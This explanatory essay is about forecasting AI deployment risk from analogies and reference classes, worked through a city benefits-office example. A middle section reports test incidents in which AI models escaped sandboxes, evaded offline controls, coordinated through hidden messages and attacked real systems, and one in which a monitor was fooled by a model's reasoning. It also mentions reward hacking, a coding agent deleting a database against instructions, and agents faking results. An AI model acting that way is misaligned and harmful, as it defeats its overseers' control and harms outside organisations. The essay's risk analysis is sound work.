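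The comparison with unaided judgment also has a weakness. The researchers did not assign experts to the two methods at random, and they counted as "unaided" 44 forecasts from people who had tried and failed to think of analogies. Returning those forecasts to the group that was asked for analogies lowers its accuracy to roughly 42 per cent, against about a third for everyone else. That is still an improvement, but a smaller one, which matters to a city whose experts may not know any similar cases.

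### Later tests on policies, investments and films

In *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* (2014), Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues tried a simpler version on two digital-technology policies in an EU country. One gave students up to €400 towards a laptop, and the other trained parents in internet safety. Experts answered five questions, such as what share of students would buy a laptop (87 per cent did). Twenty experts used unaided judgment, while another 20 listed and rated analogies before making their own forecasts.

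The average error was 95 per cent of the true value without analogies and 87 per cent with them, an improvement of 8.4 per cent. All of that gain came from one question, which asked how many weeks it would take for half the students to join. On the other four questions, the average error was about 65 per cent without analogies and 72 per cent with them. Most experts recalled few cases, about one per policy on average.

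Five experienced people who met over dinner and pooled their analogies did far better, with an average error of 43 per cent. But in Green and Armstrong's test, experts who consulted others were no more accurate than those who worked alone. One group of five is too few to settle whether pooling helps, but the benefits officer could easily try it by asking a caseworker, a welfare lawyer and an engineer to bring their own lists to one meeting.

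The best evidence for using a larger set of cases comes from business. *Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) reports two studies. In one, on private-equity investments, forming a reference class of analogies worked better than using a few analogies familiar to the decision maker. In the other, on film revenues, people rated how similar a new film was to past ones, and a simple statistical procedure turned the ratings into a forecast. This method, called *similarity-based forecasting*, beat regression models, which fit an equation to past data.

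Part of the advantage in the investment study may come from correcting optimism. Simple Model's *Challenges Forecasting Private Equity Returns*, which relies on David Epstein's book *Range*, reports that investors forecast returns 50 per cent higher on deals they were working on than on very similar outside deals. A vendor forecasting its own product's performance is in much the same position, so a wider set of cases should help the officer there too.

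Structured use of cases isn't always the most accurate method. Green and Armstrong cite a 1993 study in which software that forecast sales promotions from past ones was no more accurate than an expert buyer. Courtney, Lovallo and Clarke (2013), in *Deciding How to Decide*, advise executives to rely on many weighted cases mainly when they don't know what causes success. McDonald's can predict a new American restaurant's performance from traffic, local population and nearby competitors. It has no such model for a public backlash over obesity, so it should study how tobacco, gambling and firearms companies handled theirs. This is advice rather than a test result, but it suits the benefits office. The officer can measure mistranslations on old claims, and needs other offices' experience mainly for things a short trial can't reveal, such as whether caseworkers will still be checking letters after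 a year.

### Weighting each case by its similarity

Someone who decides to combine cases needs a formula. Itzhak Gilboa, Offer Lieberman and David Schmeidler set out a simple one in *Empirical similarity*. Give each past case a similarity to the target, s, and an outcome, y. The estimate for the target is the average outcome, with more similar cases counting for more:

estimate = (s₁y₁ + s₂y₂ + … + sₙyₙ) / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

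The formula grew out of a theory of choice in *Case-Based Decision Theory* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1995), which proposed that people judge an action by how well it turned out in similar past cases. The theory multiplies the value of each result by the similarity of the case and adds up the products without averaging them. The sum favours familiar options. If product A brought a benefit of 2 in each of ten equally similar offices and product B brought a benefit of 5 in each of three, A scores 20 and B scores 15, although B did better on average. An assessor who wants a probability has to use the average, because the sum can exceed 1. According to *Correlation neglect and case-based decisions* (2018), Gilboa and Schmeidler meant their theory to complement expected utility theory and to apply when the decision maker can't list the possible states of the world.

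Suppose the officer wants to estimate the chance that the claims model will cause serious wrongful decisions about people's money. The officer scores four source cases from 0 to 1 for similarity. An outcome of 1 means that such harm occurred.

| Source case | Similarity (s) | Outcome (y) | s × y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring city's claims model | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Dutch childcare benefits | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
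| Robodebt | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Summaries of council minutes | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2.0 | | 1.0 |

The estimate is 1.0/2.0, or 50 per cent. The officer then learns that nearly all the neighbouring city's claimants write in English, and lowers that city's similarity score from 0.8 to 0.3. The estimate rises to 1.0/1.5, or 67 per cent. This one revision raises the estimate by 17 percentage points, and two careful officers could easily differ by 0.5 on the score.

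How far the answer moves depends on the number of cases. For a small change in one score, the estimate changes by about

(y − estimate) / (sum of the similarities)

times the change in the score. With the four original cases, lowering the neighbouring city's score by 0.1 adds about 2.5 points. If there were 40 cases with a total similarity of 20, the same change would add only a quarter of a point.

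The choice of cases can affect the estimate even more than the scores do. The officer knows about Robodebt and the Dutch scandal because they went badly wrong. If 20 other offices, each with a similarity of 0.5, had used comparable software without harm, adding them to the original four would cut the estimate from 50 per cent to 1.0/12.0, or about 8 per cent. Four remembered cases therefore can't give a usable probability, however carefully the officer scores them. The calculation is still worth doing because it makes the officer write down each score, so colleagues can see which one they dispute.

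*On the Definition of Objective Probabilities by Empirical Similarity* proposes estimating the similarity scores from the data instead of choosing them by hand. An analyst could, for example, look for the scores that would have best predicted each past outcome from the others. These scores would depend on what actually happened, whereas RiskLens learned its weights from a language model's judgments of relevance. But the method needs many cases with known outcomes, both good and bad.

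### One system, many classes

The same formula covers all three methods. Giving one case a similarity of 1 and every other case 0 is the same as using a single analogy. If every member of a class gets 1 and everything else gets 0, the result is the plain frequency in that class. Anyone who uses a reference class has therefore judged similarity in deciding which cases to include.

This leads to the *reference class problem*, which is that every target belongs to many classes, and the frequency of harm differs between them. *The Outside View*, a chapter by the investment writer Michael Mauboussin, gives an example from American horse racing. Among horses that won the first two races of the Triple Crown and tried for the third, nearly 90 per cent succeeded before 1950, but only three of 20 did after 1950. Someone betting on Big Brown would want the later class, because breeding had improved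 and more horses ran in each race. But Big Brown also had an impressive record, and a class of equally fast horses would be even smaller.

The benefits office might face the following choice. The figures are invented, and the last column gives the range of underlying rates that fit the count reasonably well (a 95 per cent confidence interval).

| Class | Offices | Serious wrongful refusals | Frequency | Range |
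|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits offices that use a language model on claims | 300 | 12 | 4% | 2–7% |
| Those where the model drafts refusals | 65 | 8 | 12% | 5–23% |
| Those where, in addition, no caseworker reads some claimants' languages | 5 | 2 | 40% | 5–85% |
| This vendor's customers | 40 | 0 | 0% | 0–9% |

All four frequencies are correct, and the city belongs to all four classes. The third class is most like the city but contains only five offices. The vendor will naturally cite the fourth. *Multitudinous outside views*, a forum post on the problem, raises the concern that forecasting from frequencies may be "inside-views all the way down" if the choice of class is subjective.

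The description of the target can determine which past cases an analyst looks for, before any are counted. Green and Armstrong later applied structured analogies to what they called the "global warming alarm movement". A post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), found the general approach appealing but the execution "disturbingly flawed". An analyst who describes the target as an "alarm" will look for past alarms, but the same target could be described as a prediction from physics, which would lead to a different set of cases. Similarly, describing the claims model as "office productivity software" puts it in a quite different class from describing it as "a system that refuses people rent support".

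### Reference class tennis

In Kahneman and Lovallo's terms, an *inside view* is a forecast based on the plans and details of the case at hand, and an *outside view* is one based on the statistics of similar cases. Good evidence supports the outside view for everyday tasks. In one experiment, people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and people who made no such plans expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. They would have made better forecasts by recalling when they had finished in earlier years.

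Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about risks from advanced AI, objected to extending this result too far in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, a 2010 post on the forum LessWrong. The dispute was over whether a self-improving AI would transform the world. A commenter called taw grouped that belief with other predictions of a coming new world, all of which had supposedly failed. The economist Robin Hanson chose the class of great accelerations in growth (animal brains, humans, farming and industry) and concluded that the next one might double the economy every week or two. Yudkowsky offered a third class, containing the origin of life and the arrival of human design, which suggests that anyone expecting business as usual will look foolish. He called this exchange "reference class tennis" because each side can always answer with a new class and no rule determines who has won.

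Yudkowsky's own test for using a class is whether the new case differs from the old ones no more than they differ from each other. A student's homework assignments meet this test, so the dates when the student finished past assignments are good evidence about when they will finish the next one. Farming and industry differ from a self-improving AI far more than they differ from each other. In such cases, he preferred to reason about causes and accept that the resulting predictions would be weak and vague.

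Hanson replied in the comments that he had not tried to end the discussion, and that the two views lie on a continuum. He argued that what matters is how well grounded a forecaster's concepts are. Yudkowsky's argument depended on concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improving", and Hanson wanted to know how well earlier forecasts based on them had turned out. Yudkowsky wanted both sides to describe the past events without the labels and see how much the bare facts implied about the future. An assessor can adopt both proposals.

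In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, complained that people now used "outside view" for trend extrapolation, for deferring to experts, and for the feeling that a claim sounds too weird to be true. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. He thought people were giving the other methods credibility that was justified only for reference classes. He recommended replacing both "inside view" and "outside view" with the name of the actual method, such as "analogy" or "reference class".

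Two later reviews of the post disagreed. One reviewer called a permanent ban too absolute, since people misuse plenty of good words, said the slogan had tended to make conversations worse, and thought it would be enough to ask people what they meant. The other still found it useful to distinguish between reasoning from patterns and reasoning about mechanisms, without assuming that either is better. Kokotajlo thought the milder advice sensible but stood by the stronger version, because other people had told him that the ban helped. His recommendation is easy to follow in a written risk assessment. A reviewer can check the statement "none of this vendor's 40 customers reported a wrongful refusal" but not "on the outside view, the risk is low".

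The tennis objection doesn't rule out every use of reference classes. Forecasters in Philip Tetlock's tournaments on world politics also had many classes to choose from, and the best of them still predicted well. The problem is worst when the candidate classes are very small, their members have little in common, and whoever picks the class already knows which answer it will give.

### Choosing a class for the benefits office

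Yudkowsky's barrel test holds up best in the debate. It would have helped with Ariane 5, whose early horizontal speed was far outside the range of the Ariane 4 flights. For the claims model, the officer would ask whether the city differs from the offices in a class more than those offices differ from one another. If none of the vendor's 40 customers takes claims in languages its staff can't read, the city fails the test for the class made up of those customers.

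A statistical class also has to include uneventful cases, which incident libraries leave out. Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to project management* describes reference class forecasting for transport projects, for which researchers have cost data covering 70 years. The data include projects that met their budgets as well as those that didn't.

The officer should define the class before seeing its frequency, and narrow it only for a feature that plausibly changes the risk, such as drafting refusals or working in a language nobody in the office reads. This stops people from trying one class after another until they find an answer they like, though the choice still isn't objective.

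Narrowing eventually leaves too few cases, as with the five offices in the third row. The officer doesn't have to choose between those five and the wider class of 65, because the similarity-weighted estimate can combine them. The other 60 offices had six serious failures. If each of the five counts fully and each of the 60 counts for a third, the estimate is

(2 + 6/3) / (5 + 60/3) = 4/25 = 16 per cent

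Counting the 60 offices fully gives 12 per cent, and ignoring them gives 40 per cent. Giving them a weight of a third is a judgment, so the officer should report the range as well as the middle figure.

The advice will often be the same across the whole range. Even at 12 per cent, about one office in eight would have a serious failure, which is enough to justify paying to check the original statements. If the officer would buy the model without conditions at 12 per cent but reject it at 40, arguing further about the right weight is unlikely to help. A trial on the city's own old claims would be better evidence than any of the classes.

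## Deployments with no close precedent

Suppose the city buys the claims model on condition that someone checks foreign-language statements, and the first year goes well. The vendor then offers an upgrade, an agent that writes to claimants and their employers for missing evidence and closes a claim if nothing arrives within 14 days. The officer searches the libraries again and finds no benefits office that has used anything like it. The vendor takes this as good news, but a tenants' group says the city should refuse because nobody can know what such a system will do.

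### Three degrees of novelty

Hardly any deployment is new in every respect. The mildest kind of novelty is *a known system in a new setting*, such as when the city moves its claims model from rent support to disability benefit. The officer already knows how often the model misreads a payslip, and can ask staff who have handled medical letters for years what makes the letters difficult. A trial can then measure how well the model reads them.

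In *a new combination of known parts*, each part has precedents, but the way the parts affect one another may not. The upgrade is mostly of this kind. Software has sent reminders for decades, language models write passable letters, and caseworkers have always closed abandoned claims. Since n parts form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, adding a sixth familiar part to five raises the number of pairs from ten to 15. The five new pairs may never have worked together, and the new part can also interact with larger groups of parts.

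Precedents are weakest when a system can do something its predecessors could not. Those predecessors may have been harmless only because they lacked the ability, so an assessor has to test for the ability itself.

People tend to pick the degree of novelty that suits them. The vendor will call the upgrade the same model in a new setting, and the tenants' group will call it a new capability. The officer can make the dispute more precise by listing what the agent can do that no earlier software in the office could. The only important item on that list is closing a claim without a person.

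### What follows from finding nothing

The vendor argues that no agent of this kind has ever wrongly closed a claim, so it is unlikely to happen. The argument needs three premises:

1. Such agents have had many chances to close a claim wrongly.
2. Someone would have noticed and recorded it.
3. The city's claims resemble the ones those agents handled.

All three premises can be true of an old and closely watched product. The first fails for a new product because nobody has used it, so the vendor can't advertise the agent as the first of its kind and also claim that it has a clean record.

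The tenants' group reasons in the opposite direction:

1. No earlier system resembles this one as a whole.
2. An earlier case is informative only if it resembles the new system as a whole.
3. So no earlier case is informative.

The first premise may be true, but the second is false, because a past case can serve as a warning as long as the new one shares the features that caused the harm. Long before AI, offices closed claims while the claimant's reply sat unopened in the post room, and the new agent could easily make the same mistake. The argument also defeats its own purpose, because if we could learn nothing from the past, the group would have no grounds for expecting harm.

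A larger version of this argument concerns AI as a whole. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) asks whether AI could be a "singularity", a break so sharp that familiar laws and trends stop being useful. Makrehchi reviews seven upheavals, from the invention of writing to the internet, and concludes that institutions eventually absorbed them all. But seven cases is a small sample, and one of them is the Columbian Exchange, which many of the societies it reached in the Americas did not survive.

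Makrehchi's five tests for whether old patterns still hold are more useful. They check whether simple trends still predict AI performance, whether AI systems are improving themselves without human oversight, whether audits and incident reports still reduce harm, whether computing power, energy and data still limit progress, and whether labour markets, schools and the law can adapt within years. If one of these patterns no longer holds, assessors will know which precedents to stop trusting. The officer could run a small version of the first test by checking each month whether the error rate from the trial still predicts the error rate in use.

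### How quickly a library falls behind

A deployment can also look unprecedented because the library is out of date, which can happen quickly. In the product collection behind *RiskLens*, the software that ranks past incidents for a planned product, autonomous agents made up 1.0 per cent of the products from May 2023 to October 2024 (100 of 9,688) and 18.0 per cent of those added from November 2024 to June 2026 (136 of 755). Software that follows fixed rules fell from 24.7 to 4.0 per cent of products between the two periods. An assessor who relied on cases from the first period would now find few that involve agents.

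The real increase may be smaller than the measured one. GPT-4o assigned the labels from product descriptions, and by 2025 companies had more reason to call their products agents. The second collection is also much smaller than the first. But even an increase half as large would have left many assessors with the wrong precedents.

The software's categories did not change, and GPT-4o fit every later product into them. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't show the categories are adequate. An agent that books restaurants and one that closes benefit claims may receive the same label, and a search by that label would not distinguish between them.

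### Models under test that entered real systems

In the summer of 2026, two leading developers disclosed that AI models had entered other organisations' computer systems during security tests. In such a test, a model tries to break into a mock network and find a hidden piece of text. Developers often switch off the usual safeguards to see what the model can do.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the outside company that built the tests had left a connection open. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes models that got around the controls meant to keep them offline, then entered the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face while looking for answers to their test.

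People disagreed about how new this was. OpenAI called it "an unprecedented cyber incident", according to SiliconANGLE, while the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, titled its analysis *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. Each description fits part of what happened. In a fuller assessment in September, Anthropic wrote that it had already reported recklessness and a biased reading of evidence in milder forms. But it had never run a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted area. Anthropic's case was therefore a new combination of known parts. The OpenAI incident came closer to a new capability, because agents that were meant to work separately left messages for one another and divided up the work.

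An assessor might not have seen this coming, because a precedent can exist without anyone having noticed it. In June 2026 a developer could have said in good faith that none of its models had entered an outsider's system during a test, but at Anthropic this would have been false. Anthropic did not find one case from January until August, and the two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything either. Its first review found six such runs among 141,006. A person reading 10,000 of those runs at random would have had nearly a two in three chance of finding none of the six.

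Testers should check for internet access themselves, a precaution that incident records would have justified. The coding agent that deleted a database on Replit had ignored an instruction to change nothing, and a statement in a prompt that there is no internet access is no more of a barrier. A closer precedent, Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing*, had also appeared before the July disclosures.

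The good record of released products was much weaker evidence, because those products run with safeguards that the tests left out. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's ordinary setup and instructions could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold.

Research on *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend, would have suggested a second precaution. OpenAI recalls a program from about a decade ago that was supposed to win a boat race but instead circled to collect the same targets repeatedly. An assessor who knew of this case could have asked what a model would do if it could not solve a task honestly. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. Those 198 later accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages. However,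 an assessor could not have predicted from the boat race that the agents would cooperate.

Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes offer a third precedent. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease broke out on English farms near Pirbright, where a research institute and a vaccine company both worked with the virus. Investigators concluded that the virus had probably escaped through leaking drains the two shared. People there had known for years that the pipes were old, but despite long discussions, nobody had paid to replace them. Anthropic and its partner also shared a barrier that neither had properly checked. Anthropic admits that a test containing only fictional targets "may appear to be low-risk", but judging it that way overlooks what else the model can reach.

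McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, similarly concludes that long-established security practices still decide the outcome. Better containment would probably have prevented the Anthropic incidents, but weak containment does not explain why the models attacked. Better containment also would not have been enough in a test that the UK's AI Security Institute began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's first disclosure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. According to OpenAI, the institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test's scope, two of them involving an OpenAI model.

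### Guarding against hindsight

These precedents look convincing partly because the right ones are easy to choose in hindsight. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who know how a historical episode ended judge that ending to have been more likely. An assessor in June would have had to pick these few cases out of many other warnings. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. Even one of the independent investigators of the OpenAI incident wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that much of it came as a surprise.

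Hindsight can also make a remedy look better than it is. OpenAI reports that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. But OpenAI had improved that monitoring using what it learned from the investigation, so the claim doesn't show that the tools it had in June would have worked as well.

The fairest criticism relies only on what people knew at the time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the improvised message board and gaining forbidden internet access. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, and the tests resumed after repairs. The leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board. They therefore lacked OpenAI's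 best precedent, which came from inside the company about six weeks earlier.

Assessors can now use these incidents as source cases, but they should check which account of the causes they are reading. In July Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. It was encouraged that its newest model had stopped after realising that its target was real. For the September assessment, researchers restarted the models from various points in the original runs, sometimes with altered evidence. In most of these reruns, the model that had stopped went on attacking, so its earlier decision to stop was apparently luck.

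The reruns also showed that the models needed different remedies. Clues that an attack was unauthorised made Claude Opus 4.7 much less likely to proceed. Claude Mythos 5 carried on as the signs of a real target became clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor dated 1 September, attributes the breaches to misconfigured test environments. An assessor who read only that entry might secure the network and never test how the model behaves.

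### Borrowing from nuclear weapons and other fields

When AI has no close precedent, people often look for one in another field, and nuclear technology is a common choice. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear technology. These works cover the early control of a powerful technology, competition between states, international agreements and domestic safety rules.

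Critics object that AI and nuclear technology are too different. AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, and software is much harder to monitor than uranium. Hatz replies that many uses of the analogy do not depend on close similarity. Theories of deterrence give analysts a vocabulary for describing rivalry, including how AI rivalry differs from nuclear rivalry. The history also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, since governments in the 1940s seriously considered international control of atomic energy. Failed nuclear policies can also serve as warnings.

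The last of these uses still needs a causal premise. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have given an international body control of dangerous nuclear activities. One study in the review concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Another lists secrecy, domestic politics and worsening relations between the two countries as further causes. A fairer plan for AI might succeed where the Baruch Plan failed if the first explanation is right, but fairer terms would help much less if the main cause was hostility between the powers. Hatz notes that history cannot be rerun with one factor changed, so nobody can settle the question the way Anthropic tested its models.

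A comparison is sometimes useful because it fails at an identifiable point. Several researchers propose controlling advanced chips as governments control nuclear material, since both are physical and come from few suppliers. But chips give off no radiation for inspectors to detect, and a trained model can spread as a file once someone releases it. A government using this precedent therefore knows that it needs separate solutions for detecting chips and controlling the spread of models.

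Some experimental evidence also supports borrowing from other fields. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) mainly tests how well software can predict the effects of public policies, but an appendix describes an earlier project in which researchers sorted 57 cases into seven kinds of governance failure, such as weak enforcement and rules that arrive too late. Thirty of the cases were historical ones from fields such as finance, public health and aviation. When a language model also received historical examples from outside AI, its accuracy in naming the kind of failure in unseen cases rose from 0.75 to 0.83.

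The result is encouraging but probably rests on few cases. Another test in the same appendix used 12 unseen events, and with that many, the improvement would amount to one more correct answer. The researchers wrote both the categories and the labels. When they applied the categories to 26 reports from the AI Incident Database and allowed the answer "other", only seven fitted. Most of the rest concerned harms from products.

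Le and colleagues also found that naming a failure is easier than knowing how to prevent it. When they had to choose a category for each of the 26 reports, their first or second choice matched an independently derived label for 20 of them. Their choice of which safeguard to repair matched only about 19 per cent of the time. The officer can therefore use a case from banking or medicine to learn what to worry about, but should look for the remedy in the benefits office's own procedures.

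### Starting from the control structure

An assessor without close precedents can test the new system, begin with a deployment small enough to reverse, or analyse the design. One method for analysing the design is *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. It starts from the observation that accidents can happen even when every component works as intended, because a person or machine in control relies on an incorrect model of the situation. The *STPA Handbook* (2018), by Leveson and John Thomas, divides the analysis into four steps.

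The officer first names the losses to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. The main loss here is that someone entitled to rent support goes without it, and one such condition is that the office has closed a valid claim.

The second step is to draw the *control structure*, which records what each controller can act on and how it gets feedback on the results. A simple version for the upgraded system has three controllers.

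| Controller | What it controls | How it learns the results |
|---|---|---|
| Council | income limits and deadlines | yearly appeal figures |
| Caseworker | the agent, by blocking or reversing closures | the agent's daily summary |
| Agent | requests for evidence, reminders, closing claims | emails and scanned post |

Third, the officer looks for *unsafe control actions* by asking four questions about everything a controller can do. For closing a claim, the answers might be:

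- The agent fails to close a claim that someone has withdrawn, so the office keeps paying and later demands the money back.
- The agent closes a claim although the evidence has arrived.
- The agent closes a claim at the wrong time, on day 14, when the request for evidence went out only on day 10.
- The agent stops too soon or continues too long. This question applies only to actions that take time, such as a series of reminders that ends after one email bounces.

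The last step is to work out how each unsafe action could happen. Suppose the post room scans letters on Mondays and Thursdays. A claimant's payslip arrives on Thursday afternoon, after the scan, and the deadline passes on Friday. The agent closes the claim because it has no record of the payslip. The caseworker reads "no evidence received" in the summary and sees no reason to object. The claimant loses the rent money even though the scanner, the agent and the caseworker each did what they were supposed to do.

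A trial on old claims would probably miss this problem, because every document in the archive has already been scanned. A simple fix is to bar the agent from closing a claim until the post room confirms that it has scanned everything that arrived before the deadline. The officer can test this by posting a payslip just before a deadline.

The table also shows a weakness in how the agent is supervised. The caseworker learns about the agent's work only from the agent's own summary, so the caseworker repeats any mistake the agent makes. Anthropic found the same weakness when it tested a new monitor on records of its incidents. The monitor missed the Claude Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. The benefits office could avoid this by giving caseworkers the post room's log as well as the summary.

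Researchers have begun to use STPA on AI. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), by Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues, applied it to three kinds of system, from a simple statistical model to generative AI, and found that the main steps needed only a few changes. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), by Simon Mylius, analysed a published scenario in which a developer has to stop an AI agent from stealing its data, and found causes that a less structured analysis might overlook. Neither study compared the hazards it listed with later harms, so the studies show that the method produces plausible hazards but not how many real ones it catches.

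STPA can also miss a route to harm that isn't in the diagram. OpenAI intended the agents in its tests to work alone, so a diagram of the intended design would have had no line between them. Anyone who has read about the incident can add that line. Knowing about it might lead the officer at the benefits office to notice that some employers will use their own agents to answer the city's requests, and to ask what happens if an employer's agent and the city's misunderstand each other.

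Like other hazard analyses, the method doesn't show which problems on a long list are most likely. The officer has a reason to start with the risk that caseworkers fail to block a wrongful closure, because human review did not protect the parents in the Dutch childcare scandal.
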